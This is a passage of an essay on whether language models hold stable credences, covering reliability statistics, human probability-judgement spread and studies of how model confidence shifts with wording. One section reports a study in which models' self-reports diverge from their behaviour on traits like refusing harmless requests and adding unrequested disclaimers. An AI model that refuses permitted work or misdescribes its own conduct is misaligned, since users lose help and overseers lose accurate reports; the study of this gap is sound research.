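### Where the cut-offs come from

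Koo and Li suggest interpreting an ICC below 0.5 as poor reliability, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good, and above 0.9 as excellent. They credit a textbook by Portney and Watkins and say there are "no standard values for acceptable reliability using ICC". AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlation & Multivariate Analysis*, a handbook chapter on agreement between raters, likewise identifies no accepted criterion and offers the Koo and Li scale as a proposal.

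Researchers also use other scales. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, which describes a set of speech recordings, cites Koo and Li for different bands, with "poor" ending at 0.40 and "excellent" starting at 0.75. On that scale, an ICC of 0.77 is excellent rather than good. Only the cut-off of 0.5 has an obvious meaning, since below it error variance exceeds true variance. The other cut-offs are round numbers that became customary, and Liljequist and colleagues advise judging whether an ICC is high enough by what the method is for.

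The choice of ICC formula also affects the result. *Intraclass correlations* (1979) distinguished six forms, and later statisticians listed ten. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, found no consensus on which form suits test-retest studies. A calculated ICC is also only an estimate, so Koo and Li recommend using at least 30 varied subjects and three raters, and they apply the bands to the 95% confidence interval. In one of their examples, the ICC is 0.932 but the interval runs from 0.879 to 0.965, so the reliability should be described as "good to excellent".

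### Two models with the same spread

The bands can't be used to set a limit on acceptable spread, because two models with identical spreads can fall at opposite ends of the scale. Suppose two models each answer four questions, with each question worded three ways.

| Question | Model A's readings | Model B's readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92, 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
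| 3 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.83, 0.88, 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.81, 0.86, 0.91 |

Every row for both models has a spread of 0.05, so MSW is 0.0025 throughout. Model A's means range from 0.10 to 0.85, which makes its MSB 0.3125. Its ICC is (0.3125 − 0.0025) / (0.3125 + 0.0050), or about 0.98. Model B's means range only from 0.86 to 0.92, which makes its MSB 0.0020. Its ICC is (0.0020 − 0.0025) / (0.0020 + 0.0050), or about −0.07, effectively zero.

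The standard error of measurement is 0.05 for both models. The difference between two single readings contains two errors, so its standard error is √2 × 0.05, or about 0.07. Two readings must therefore differ by about 0.14 (1.96 × 0.07) before the difference is clearly more than noise. The means for any two of Model A's questions differ by at least 0.25, while those for any two of Model B's differ by at most 0.06.

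Model B's low ICC doesn't show that its confidence is less stable, because the model may assign similar probabilities to the four claims. If the researcher also asked about the negations of those claims, and Model B returned means of 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 with the same scatter, its ICC over all eight questions would be 0.99, even though none of the readings for the original four had changed. Four questions are also far too few to estimate an ICC precisely. The standard 95% interval for Model B's original ICC runs from about −0.40 to 0.78, which doesn't even exclude good reliability.

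Rearranging the formula for R gives the largest spread that a chosen reliability allows, σ_T × √((1 − R) / R). This limit depends on how widely the true scores vary.

| True scores in the question set | Largest spread for R = 0.5 | For R = 0.75 | For R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Evenly spaced from 0.8 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

If a model's typical spread were 0.15, like that of the three lake readings, its reliability would be 0.79 on the wide set of questions (good by Koo and Li's bands) and 0.13 on the narrow one (poor). But whether a model has a credence about the depth of Lake Baikal can't depend on which other questions a researcher put on the list. The standard error of measurement doesn't change merely because the list gets longer or more varied, so it is a better basis than reliability for setting a tolerance on a particular claim.

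The judges in Yagubyan's study resemble Model B. They also scored each of 58 answers 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, and across both models about 45% of the variance in scores was noise. But Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, and this lack of variety lowers the coefficients. The standard error was about 0.60 points, which gives a margin of 1.2 points either side of a single score. Two single scores would have to differ by about 1.7 points for us to tell them apart. These figures are a better guide than the ICC to how reliably the judges would score more varied answers, though the error might grow in the middle of the scale, where scores have more room to move.

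### When every wording shifts the answers equally

The one-way ICC does not account for which wording produced each reading. Suppose that, in the example, each wording shifts all the answers by the same amount, with the third wording always giving the highest reading and the first always the lowest. The order of the answers is then the same under every wording. Liljequist and colleagues call this kind of shift bias, and warn that the one-way ICC is misleading when it is present.

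Of the two other forms, the consistency ICC ignores the shift and is exactly 1 for both models, while the absolute-agreement ICC counts it as error and is 0.98 for Model A and 0.21 for Model B. Model B would rank its four claims in the same order under every wording, even though rewording moves its numbers by more than the claims differ from one another. That would justify attributing an order of confidence to it, but not exact credences. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three forms, because a consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC indicates that something is shifting all the answers together.

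This works only when the same set of wordings applies to every question. If a researcher rewrites each question separately, "wording 3" of one question has nothing in common with "wording 3" of another, and the one-way form is the natural choice. *Establishing reliable neural health measures in adult cochlear implant users* uses the one-way form for a similar reason, since each participant had a separate schedule of test sessions.

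### Constant answers

A model that answered 0.70 to every question in every wording would satisfy any tolerance that only set a maximum spread, because its answers would not vary. But those answers would show nothing about its confidence in any claim, since it would give the same number to "1 + 1 = 2" and "1 + 1 = 3". Its ICC would be undefined (0 divided by 0).

*Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports that GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, gave almost the same answer across runs to a key question in six of 14 psychology studies, which made the planned analysis of those six impossible. People's answers to those questions varied widely. The researchers labelled a response a "correct answer" if at least 99% of runs gave it, though the questions concerned matters such as politics and morality that have no agreed answer. Such uniformity is compatible with a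 firm view, but one question can't show whether the model would give the same answer to everything else. A rule about spread must therefore also require that readings differ between claims that ought to get different degrees of confidence.

### What averaging hides

A researcher who finds low reliability can raise it by averaging. The mean of k independent readings keeps all the true-score variance and only 1/k of the error variance, so its reliability is

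R_k = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E² / k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

By the Spearman-Brown formula, if single readings have a reliability of 0.10, the mean of 81 readings has a reliability of 0.90. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single person's rating of accuracy was 0.31 in one group of 265 people, but the ICC for the group's average was 0.99. Averaging enough readings can make any reliability above zero look excellent.

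A high R_k is therefore weak evidence of steady confidence unless k is small. Koo and Li say that the choice between a single-reading and an average ICC should depend on how people will use the measurement. If a credence is an inner state reported with error, averaging is a sensible way to estimate that state, and R_k describes how well the average does so. But if a credence is a disposition to bet or act, the reliability of single readings matters more, because a model usually acts on one prompt without first averaging its responses to 81 versions of it.

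A language model's average over many questionnaire items can be much more repeatable than its answers to single items. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires written for people, one item at a time and at a temperature of 1. Three items appeared twice with identical prompts. In 139 pairs of valid responses to these items, the two answers matched exactly 70.5% of the time, and their correlation after standardisation was 0.55. Another 35 items appeared in more than one questionnaire with the same response scale. When they averaged each model's standardised responses over these 35 items, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.915.

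Some of this is surely noise averaging out over repeated readings. Applied mechanically, the Spearman-Brown formula turns 0.55 into 0.98 for 35 readings, but the two correlations come from different items, so they don't test the formula. More importantly, an average over 35 different statements measures how high a model's answers are in general, not its answer to any one statement. Similarly, a model's average confidence over a thousand claims could be almost perfectly reliable, which would show that the model is generally bold or cautious but not that it has a stable credence in any of those claims.

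### Why unreliable readings predict badly

Low reliability also limits how well a reading can predict anything else. If the errors are unrelated to some other quantity Y, such as the prices at which a model will bet, only the true-score part of the reading can correlate with Y. The observed correlation is then the correlation between the true score and Y multiplied by √R, so it can't exceed √R. With a reliability of 0.40, the limit is about 0.63, even if the model's bets follow its true scores perfectly.

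When Y contains error too, the limit is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the confidence readings and the bets each had a reliability of 0.40, their correlation could not exceed 0.40. A weak correlation between stated confidence and behaviour may therefore come from noisy measurement. Researchers can check by dividing the observed correlation by the limit. With a limit of 0.63, an observed correlation of 0.50 corresponds to 0.79 between the true scores and Y. An observed correlation of 0.10 corresponds to only 0.16, so noise can't explain why it is weak.

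*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) applied this reasoning to what models say about themselves. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviour typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five scales, and scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or higher. People then rated samples of the models' behaviour on the same five traits. The reliabilities of these ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, which capped their correlations with the models' self-descriptions at values from 0.55 to 0.78, but the average correlation was only 0.09.

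The shortfall was clearest for guardedness (how cautious a model is). Raters scored this trait more reliably than any other, but their scores had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' own answers. Verbosity was the exception, with a correlation of 0.40, although with only 25 models the confidence interval included zero. The models' answers were very repeatable but, for most traits, almost unrelated to their behavior.

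Repeatability also didn't extend to a different format. Some items asked directly about a tendency, and others described a scenario and offered four responses. The models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, with a mean correlation of −0.07. A scenario isn't just a rewording of a direct question, so this isn't strictly a failure of parallel-forms reliability. But it shows that scores can agree almost perfectly over 30 repeats of an item and still depend on the kind of item.

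### Can reliability show that there is something to measure?

Psychologists developed reliability standards to assess measuring instruments. A bathroom scale is reliable if it gives consistent readings, but nobody uses that consistency to prove that people have weight. With language models, the standards would have to help us decide whether there are credences to measure, and critics can fairly object that they were never meant for that.

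Lin sets out a principle from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Good statistics don't establish that the attribute exists. A model may reliably agree with "I worry about the future", but that doesn't show it has anything like anxiety, which in people involves a lasting self and a body that threats can harm.

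Experiments on people show that this worry arises in practice. In a set of studies by Maul, people answered questionnaires that had no subject. One replaced "intelligence" with the made-up word "gavagai" in a scale about whether people can change their intelligence. Another used Latin filler text, and a third used items that were only a number. All three had high internal consistency, meaning that people who gave high answers to some items tended to give high answers to the others. The figures were 0.91, 0.96 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

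Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, looked for the cause of this consistency. Of 610 people given the "gavagai" items, 81% said they had assigned the word a meaning, so most respondents had a subject in mind. A second group of 548 people rated themselves on invented adjectives such as "cethonit". A model with a single underlying trait fitted their answers almost perfectly, but on closer analysis the respondents fell into three groups: those who chose the middle of the scale, those who disagreed with everything, and those who answered more or less at random. The consistency came from stable differences in how people responded, not from any trait the questionnaire named.

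The same could happen with a model's confidence readings. If a model returned a high number whenever a claim mentioned a familiar subject and a low number otherwise, its readings over a varied set of claims might have a reliability of 0.98 across runs and wordings, but they would measure familiarity rather than credence. Asking about a single well-chosen claim and its negation can reveal this. A credence of 0.85 that Lake Baikal is more than 1,600 metres deep goes with a credence of 0.15 that it isn't, but a familiarity score would be about 0.85 for both sentences because they mention the same lake.

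The best reply to the objection is that a reliability test can still show when readings give no reason to attribute a credence. A credence is confidence in a particular proposition. If a model's readings for the same claim differ as much as its readings for different claims, they reflect nothing specific to that claim and so give no reason to attribute a credence in it. This reasoning doesn't assume that credences exist, because it compares readings only with other readings.

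The reply works only if the questions cover a wide range. Poor reliability over four claims to which the model may assign equal credence, as in Model B's case, is no evidence against its having credences. If reliability were poor over several hundred claims, from plain truths to plain falsehoods, that would be strong evidence that this method doesn't reveal any credences. It still wouldn't prove that the model has none, since a probe might reveal credences that stated probabilities don't. But anyone who still attributed credences to the model would need other evidence.

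## How much people's probability judgements vary when repeated

The conventional cut-offs for reliability are round numbers that set no natural limit on the spread of repeated judgements, but people's judgements might supply one. According to the parity argument, if a language model's spread is no larger than people's, the spread alone can't rule out attributing a credence to the model. To apply this argument, we need to know how large people's spread is and what causes it.

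Wallsten and Budescu (1983), in *State of the Art---Encoding Subjective Probabilities*, reviewed the early research. They treated methods of eliciting probabilities as ordinary psychological scales, and so asked how reliable, consistent and valid the answers were. They related their findings to the view that subjective probabilities are vague. A later paper, *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes*, said that nobody had yet done a comprehensive study of reliability, and compared answers that people gave as numbers, pie diagrams and odds. Even now, few experiments report how much one person's answers to the same question vary, so readers usually have to work it out from other published figures.

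### The same people, the same questions

In *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000), 64 volunteers spent about an hour giving probabilities from 0% to 100% to statements such as "In 1992 the population of Atlanta exceeded that of Buffalo". The payment scheme rewarded them most, on average, for reporting their actual confidence. Each statement appeared twice, at least 100 trials apart, and so did its reverse, with Buffalo ahead of Atlanta. The researchers subtracted the answers to false statements from 100%, which gave them four estimates per person for each pair of cities. The correlation between two sets of the same person's estimates averaged 0.66.

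If that correlation measures reliability, about a third of the variance was error. Individual estimates had a standard deviation of roughly 0.39, so the typical error in one estimate was about 0.39 × √(1 − 0.66), or 0.23. This figure is rough because the standard deviation pools all 64 people, but it is well above the 0.15 for the lake readings.

The reversed statements help check whether people were reporting more than how familiar the cities were. All six correlations between a person's four sets of estimates were similar, so people were about as consistent when a statement was reversed as when it was repeated unchanged. Estimates that reflected only familiarity would have produced a negative correlation between the original and reversed statements after the subtraction.

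When people could choose any whole percentage, almost 85% of their estimates were still multiples of 10. Rounding to the nearest ten adds a typical error of only 0.03 (a tenth of the scale divided by √12), which is small compared with 0.23. People's preference for 0, 50 and 100 may matter more. Answers at or near those values made up 62% of estimates when people could answer freely, compared with 43% when they had to pick one of eleven options. Someone who writes 50 for "no idea" and later 100 for "fairly sure" has moved half the length of the scale, though her confidence may have changed much less. A finer scale doesn't necessarily make answers more reliable. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* reports that seven-point rating scales were consistently as reliable as a scale from 0 to 100.

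Vul and Pashler's 2008 experiment on repeated guesses provides a second set of figures. People answered eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then had to answer them again without warning. One group did so immediately and another after three weeks. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with more people in the immediate group and a preregistered plan. A guess at a percentage corresponds to a credence in a claim, though it is not quite the same thing. The share of airports that are American, for example, is the probability that an airport picked at random is American.

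Steegen and colleagues report how far the guesses were from the truth, and the spread follows from that. If two guesses miss by a and b, their average misses by (a + b)/2, and

(a − b)² = 2(a² + b²) − 4((a + b)/2)².

In the replication's immediate group, the mean squared errors were 589 for the first guess, 615 for the second and 541 for their average. The mean squared gap between guesses was therefore 2 × (589 + 615) − 4 × 541 = 244, so the typical gap was 15.6 percentage points. Dividing by √2 gives a spread of 11 points, or 0.11. The same calculation works for the other groups.

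| Experiment | People | Interval | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 64 | Within an hour | About 0.23 |
| Vul and Pashler | 255 | Immediate | 0.13 |
| Vul and Pashler | 173 | Three weeks | 0.16 |
| Steegen and colleagues | 471 | Immediate | 0.11 |
| Steegen and colleagues | 140 | Three weeks | 0.13 |

Participants in both experiments on repeated guesses were asked for a second guess that differed from their first, which may have inflated the spread.

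In all four of these groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, as we would expect if the guesses were partly independent attempts at the same quantity. Ariely and colleagues found almost no benefit from averaging one person's two estimates, although averaging the estimates of two people did improve their quality. They suggest that two estimates may be too few to show a gain when the correlation is as high as 0.66, or that one person's repeats draw on the same information, so averaging can only remove random error.

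### Average confidence is steadier than confidence in a claim

Recent retest studies of confidence often report higher reliability, but usually for a person's average over many answers. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, 110 volunteers played a 100-trial game twice, typically two days apart. The intraclass correlation for their mean confidence was 0.86. As with the questionnaire averages for language models, this is evidence that a person's general level of confidence is stable, but not that their confidence in any one item is.

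Other measures are less reliable. *Consistency within change* measured people's confidence as they made predictions in a task whose underlying pattern sometimes changed. Ratings were very consistent within a session, at 0.91 or above, but reliability between sessions was mostly moderate and went as low as 0.48. Consistency within a session is much easier to measure, but looking at it alone would make confidence seem far more stable than it is.

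*Temporal stability of Bayesian belief updating in perceptual decision-making* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.36 for a measure of how uncertain people took visual information to be. With about 30 people, the 95% interval ran from 0.01 to 0.63. The measure also did not differ clearly between displays with narrow and wide scatter, so it may not have captured uncertainty.

### How random error can look like bias

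Random error does more than scatter people's answers. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) examines two findings that seem to contradict each other. When researchers compare people's estimates with an event's known objective probability, the estimates tend to be too close to 0.5, which looks like underconfidence. But when researchers collect all the claims that people rated at, say, 90%, fewer than 90% of them usually turn out to be true, which looks like overconfidence.

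Ariely and colleagues describe a model by Erev and colleagues in which a person has a base confidence in a claim, and random fluctuations enter both when she forms her opinion and when she turns it into a number. Suppose her base confidence is always right. She judges equal numbers of claims with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and her reports are equally often 0.2 too low, correct and 0.2 too high. She then says 0.9 only about claims whose probability is 0.7, so only 70% of those claims are true, and she looks overconfident. But if a claim is certain to be true, any error must lower her report, so her average report is below 1 and she looks underconfident.

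Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because most people were still overconfident after Budescu, Wallsten and others corrected part of the city data for random error. But if the errors in a language model's readings follow the noise model, the average reading will be too moderate near 0 and 1, however many readings are taken.

### Judging from a few remembered cases

In Erev's model, the error disturbs a confidence that the person already has. Other psychologists think the variation comes from how people arrive at a probability. Suppose someone judges how likely it is that a train will be late by calling N journeys to mind and reporting the share that were late. If each journey she recalls has a chance p of being a late one, independently of the others, her answers will vary from one occasion to the next with

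spread = √(p(1 − p)/N).

At p = 0.5, the spread is 0.16 if she recalls 10 journeys and 0.05 if she recalls 100. At p = 0.9, it is 0.09 for 10 journeys. The spread should therefore be largest in the middle of the scale and shrink towards zero at either end, where nearly all the journeys she recalls have the same outcome.

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) summarises earlier work in which people's repeated judgements varied more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. But in five experiments on dice by Tee, Sundh and colleagues (2024), people's judgements varied most below 0.5. A similar link between confidence and consistency appears in answers that aren't probabilities. In *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions*, people answered the same items in five blocks, and the surer they were of their first answer, the more likely they were to repeat it.

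*How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* proposes estimating how many cases people recall from the variance between their repeated judgements. Rearranging the formula gives N = p(1 − p)/spread², so a spread of 0.13 near the middle of the scale corresponds to about 15 cases, and a spread of 0.23 to about five. These estimates are too low if some of the variation has other causes, such as careless responding. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) allows for this in a model of how people estimate proportions, which splits the variance over repeated trials into a sensory part, from taking in the display, and a motor part, from giving the answer.

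In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) assume that judgements vary because people misread their memories at random, instead of because they recall a random selection of them. In their model, a person has m memories, each with a flag that records whether event A happened. She counts all the flags, but misreads each one with a small probability d. If P is the true proportion of memories in which A happened, her average estimate is P + d − 2dP. With d = 0.1, a true proportion of 0.9 gives an average of 0.82, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. The variance around that average is d(1 − d)/m whatever the value of P, so this model doesn't predict that estimates vary most when P is near 0.5.

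Costello and Watts also tested whether orderly probabilities lie behind the noise. By the laws of probability,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Noise biases people's estimates of the probabilities of A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", but the biases should cancel when the last two estimates are subtracted from the sum of the first two. In two experiments, people's individual estimates were biased, but the result of this calculation averaged very close to 0, the value the laws of probability require. The error account of credence needs this kind of evidence from related claims, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because someone who estimated both "A and B" and "A or B" by averaging her estimates for A and B would also get exactly 0 without following the laws of probability.

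Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suggest that the brain may approximate probabilities by sampling rather than represent them explicitly. Small samples often give extreme proportions, so in their model the person corrects the estimate with a prior, an expectation about what probabilities are generally like. If the prior treats every probability as equally likely, a sample in which nine of ten trains are late gives an estimate of (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83, instead of 0.90. The correction also makes repeated estimates vary less. With ten samples per estimate and an underlying probability of 0.5, their standard deviation falls from 0.16 to 0.13.

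*Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases* explains that the noise model and the Bayesian sampler make equivalent predictions about average judgements, so we need repeated judgements to distinguish them. The difference is easiest to see if we give several sources of variation the same spread at 0.5 and compare their spreads at other probabilities. The last row uses the assumption in Lindley and colleagues' worked model that errors in log-odds are equally large across the scale.

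| Source of the variation | Spread at 0.5 | At 0.9 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling ten cases | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Misreading a fixed set of memories | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Equal errors in log-odds | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

If sampling is the main cause, a tolerance based on human judgements has to vary with the probability being judged. At 0.9, it should be about 60% of what it is at 0.5. In log-odds, it should instead be larger at 0.9. With 100 cases, the sampling formula implies a spread of about 0.20 in log-odds at p = 0.5 and about 0.33 at p = 0.9.

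### What a fair comparison with models needs

People remember their earlier answers, which makes their judgements look steadier than they are. Ariely and colleagues concede that their correlation of 0.66 may partly reflect memory. In both experiments on repeated guesses, the spread was about 20% larger when people guessed again after three weeks than when they did so immediately, as would be expected if memories faded. But the two intervals involved different people, and in the replication one group answered in a supervised room and the other over the internet.

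Separate calls to a language model share no memory, so the variation in its answers should be compared with the spread people would show if they forgot their first answers. That spread is probably larger than the one researchers have measured. A longer interval between sessions helps people forget, but it also gives them time to learn. If someone reads an article about airports between sessions, her second answer ought to be different, and the change is not a sign of instability.

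Most of the human experiments also repeat a question in the same words, so their results can fairly be compared with a model's resampling spread but not with its rewording spread. The reversed city statements come closest to a human rewording test, although reversing a statement turns the proposition into its opposite, and the researchers had to convert the answers before comparing them. Temperature has no human counterpart, because people can't switch off the randomness in their answers. The comparison should therefore leave out model readings taken at a temperature of zero.

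The comparison must also allow for where the answers fall on the probability scale. Suppose a person's answers to one question average 0.50 with a spread of 0.11, and a model's answers to another average 0.95 with a spread of 0.05. The model's spread is about half the person's, but by the sampling formula both correspond to about 20 cases, so the whole difference could come from the position on the scale. A better comparison would give people and models the same claims in the same format, and compare spreads only between claims with similar average answers.

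If each call to a model counts as a separate subject, as it would if virtual instances hold credences, then variation between calls should be compared with disagreement between different people. In the city experiment, the average correlation between two people's estimates was 0.57, not far below the 0.66 for one person's repeated estimates, although the researchers averaged each person's answers before comparing people, which tends to raise the correlation. On a topic where people share much of the same information, a person's second estimate may be only a little closer to her first than someone else's would be.

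### Human scatter as a tolerance

Taken at face value, the experiments show a spread of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 in people's judgements. If that holds for claims in the middle of the scale, sampling would reduce it to between about 0.06 and 0.12 for claims near 0.9. The lake readings, with an average of 0.75 and a spread of 0.15, would be within the human range. A much larger spread wouldn't by itself mean that a model lacks credences, because nobody has shown that the most erratic people in these experiments lacked degrees of confidence. The human figures measure how much variation we already accept when we credit people with degrees of confidence, and we may be accepting too much.

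With a spread of 0.15, two single answers must differ by about 0.42 (1.96 × √2 × 0.15) before the difference is clearly more than noise. One answer per claim is then enough to tell likely claims from unlikely ones, but not to tell 0.75 from 0.60. This suggests an objection to using human parity as a tolerance. People's scatter may show that exact credences are an idealisation, and if so, a model that varies no more than people do hasn't been shown to have one. Wallsten and Budescu's link between reliability and vague probabilities gives some support to this objection, as does the suggestion by Zhu and colleagues that the brain doesn't represent probabilities explicitly.

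A defender of exact credences can reply that sampling requires something stable to sample from. If 75% of the trains someone recalls would be late in the long run, then 0.75 describes a lasting fact about her, even if she never thinks of that number. This reply fits the view that a credence is a state people report with error. It fits less well with the view that a credence is a disposition to bet, because she decides each bet from a single small sample, and may bet as if the probability were 0.6 today and 0.9 next week.

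The objection is much weaker against degrees of confidence in general. A correlation of 0.66 is far from zero, and people's answers kept most of their consistency when the statements were reversed. People were clearly more confident of some claims than of others, and remained so when the same claims came up again later in the session. The human data therefore support an ordering or a band. By the same standard, we can say that a language model with a spread of 0.15 is fairly confident that Lake Baikal is more than 1,600 metres deep, but the comparison with people doesn't justify saying that its credence is 0.75.

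## How much model confidence varies with wording and resampling

People's repeated probability judgements have a spread of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Most confidence readings from language models seem to vary less than that when only the wording of an instruction changes. Xia and colleagues tested ten methods on eleven models and found an average spread of about 0.01 for stated probabilities. But this spread is about six times as large when the confidence question itself changes, and some of the stability comes from models giving nearly the same number whatever they have answered.

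### Ten versions of one instruction

The eleven models were GPT-4o and ten open models with between 7 and 123 billion parameters. Each answered 1,000 questions from each of four sets: SciQ (science), PopQA (facts about more and less famous subjects), Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) and TriviaQA (quiz questions). Xia and colleagues varied only the instruction that went with each question, using ten versions such as "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer for the question without explanation".

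They counted only the versions that led a model to the same answer, in meaning, as its answer to the first version. For each question they took the standard deviation of the readings, then averaged over all N questions and subtracted the result from 1:

robustness = 1 − (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N) / N.

Here s_i is the spread for question i, so a robustness of 0.95 means an average spread of 0.05. The table gives their scores as average spreads, showing the lowest and highest among the four question sets.

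| Method | Where the number comes from | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model writes a number | 0.01–0.02 |
| P(True) | Normalised probability that the model calls its answer "True" | 0.05–0.07 |
| Sequence likelihood | Probability of the answer's tokens, adjusted for length | 0.05–0.06 |
| Platt scaling | Sequence likelihood, rescaled to fit known results | 0.01 |
| Boosted probability | Dominant token probabilities in the answer | 0.01–0.02 |
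| SAPLMA | Probe at the answer's last token | 0.08–0.14 |
| P(IK) | Probe at the question's last token | 0.02–0.04 |
| Attention score | A statistic of the model's attention patterns | 0.01 |
| Hidden score | A statistic of the model's activations | 0.01–0.02 |
| Calib1 | A separate model that reads the question and answer | 0.01–0.02 |

The average spread for stated confidence was 0.01 on SciQ and 0.02 on PopQA, compared with 0.05 and 0.07 for P(True) and 0.11 and 0.08 for SAPLMA. Only SAPLMA's spread reached the range found in people.

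These figures are averages over models, and the ranking of methods varies between models. For GPT-4o, stated confidence had a spread of 0.038, compared with only 0.024 for P(True). Larger models tended to be slightly steadier, though not for every method, and models trained to reason at length gave similar results to the others.

### Rewording the confidence question

Stated confidence varies little partly because of how the test is designed. The model answers first, then states its confidence in response to a second prompt. If ten instructions all lead to the same answer, the second prompt is almost identical each time, so greedy decoding tends to produce the same number. Xia and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.

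They also kept the answer instruction the same and worded the confidence question in seven ways. Five versions asked for a number, using different scales and key words. The other two offered 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", one as a plain list and the other as lettered options. The average spread rose from 0.014 to 0.087. It was lowest on SciQ, at 0.072, and highest on PopQA, at 0.105.

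Some of this increase comes from turning words into numbers. "Almost Certain" counts as 0.95, so a model that always chose the top of the scale would score 1.00 on the five numerical versions and 0.95 on the two verbal ones, which alone gives a spread of about 0.02 across the seven versions. The "certainty" version, whose scale goes up to 10 as printed, could also have put some readings on the wrong scale. In the models that Xia and colleagues examined version by version, changing the scale or key word affected the readings less than the phrase lists did. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had particular trouble with the lettered options.

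For claims with a probability near 0.9, the human figures implied a spread of about 0.06 to 0.12. If most stated confidence is near 0.9, the models' spread of 0.087 is similar to people's. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because the people usually saw the same wording twice.

The format in which a model is asked for its confidence can greatly change the answer. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4-turbo about its answers to 187 questions on causal judgement. When they asked for a score out of 100, it gave 95 or more for 78% of its answers. When they asked for fair betting odds that an answer was correct, it gave even odds 22% of the time and lower odds for all the rest. Taken literally, those odds mean that it considered none of its answers more likely right than wrong. Pawitan and Holmes note that different models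 interpret the word "odds" differently, so the contrast may come from confusion about odds rather than doubt about the answers. Still, a researcher who used only one of the two formats could not have noticed the problem.

### What an average spread can hide

An average spread of 0.014 could mean that the readings vary slightly on every question or widely on a few. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest possible spread is 0.5, which occurs when half the readings are 0 and half are 1. If 2.8% of questions had that spread and the rest had none, the average would be 0.014.

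In one such case from Xia and colleagues, a TriviaQA question asks for the element with the symbol Ti. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but its stated confidence was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five. Averaging these readings would give 0.5 and make the model look undecided, though none of the ten was close to that. For the same answers, SAPLMA's scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.98, while Calib1 gave 0.61 every time.

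The pattern can also be reversed. When Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model named the electrode at which oxidation occurs, its stated confidence was 0.95 under every instruction, but P(True) was 1.00 five times and 0.00 five times. Steady readings from one method therefore don't guarantee steady readings from another on the same question.

The rule that only equivalent answers count also removes the cases where we would expect confidence to change most. On average, it excluded 36% of the instructions on PopQA and 12% on TriviaQA because they led to a different answer. The rule makes sense for comparing readings of the same answer, but a change of answer also affects the model's confidence in the old one. Suppose six instructions lead a model to name one city with a confidence of 0.95, and four lead it to name another, also with 0.95. The robustness score would be 1. But only one city can be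 right, so by the laws of probability, a confidence of 0.95 in the second city leaves at most 0.05 for the first. The model's confidence in the first city is therefore 0.95 under six instructions and at most 0.05 under the other four, which gives a standard deviation of at least 0.44.

### Rewording the question itself

The ten instructions left the question unchanged, but in *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded the question itself. They recorded only the models' answers, not the models' confidence in them. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded near copies and any that failed either of two automatic checks for sameness of meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs judged that both questions meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the question set.

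The team then tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, using greedy decoding. Accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but results for individual questions were much less stable. A model's most common result across the paraphrases differed from its result on the original wording for up to 23% of questions. Up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained at least two different results, where a result could be correct, incorrect or, on the factual questions, not attempted. One small Qwen model's most common results on the TruthfulQA set differed from its original results for 23% of questions, but its accuracy was exactly the same because the gains and losses cancelled out.

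Stronger models were more consistent, though not uniformly. GPT-4.1's result changed on 3% of school mathematics problems and 14% of the hard factual questions in SimpleQA. Faghih and colleagues also cite earlier work by Sclar and colleagues, who found that trivial formatting changes could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points.

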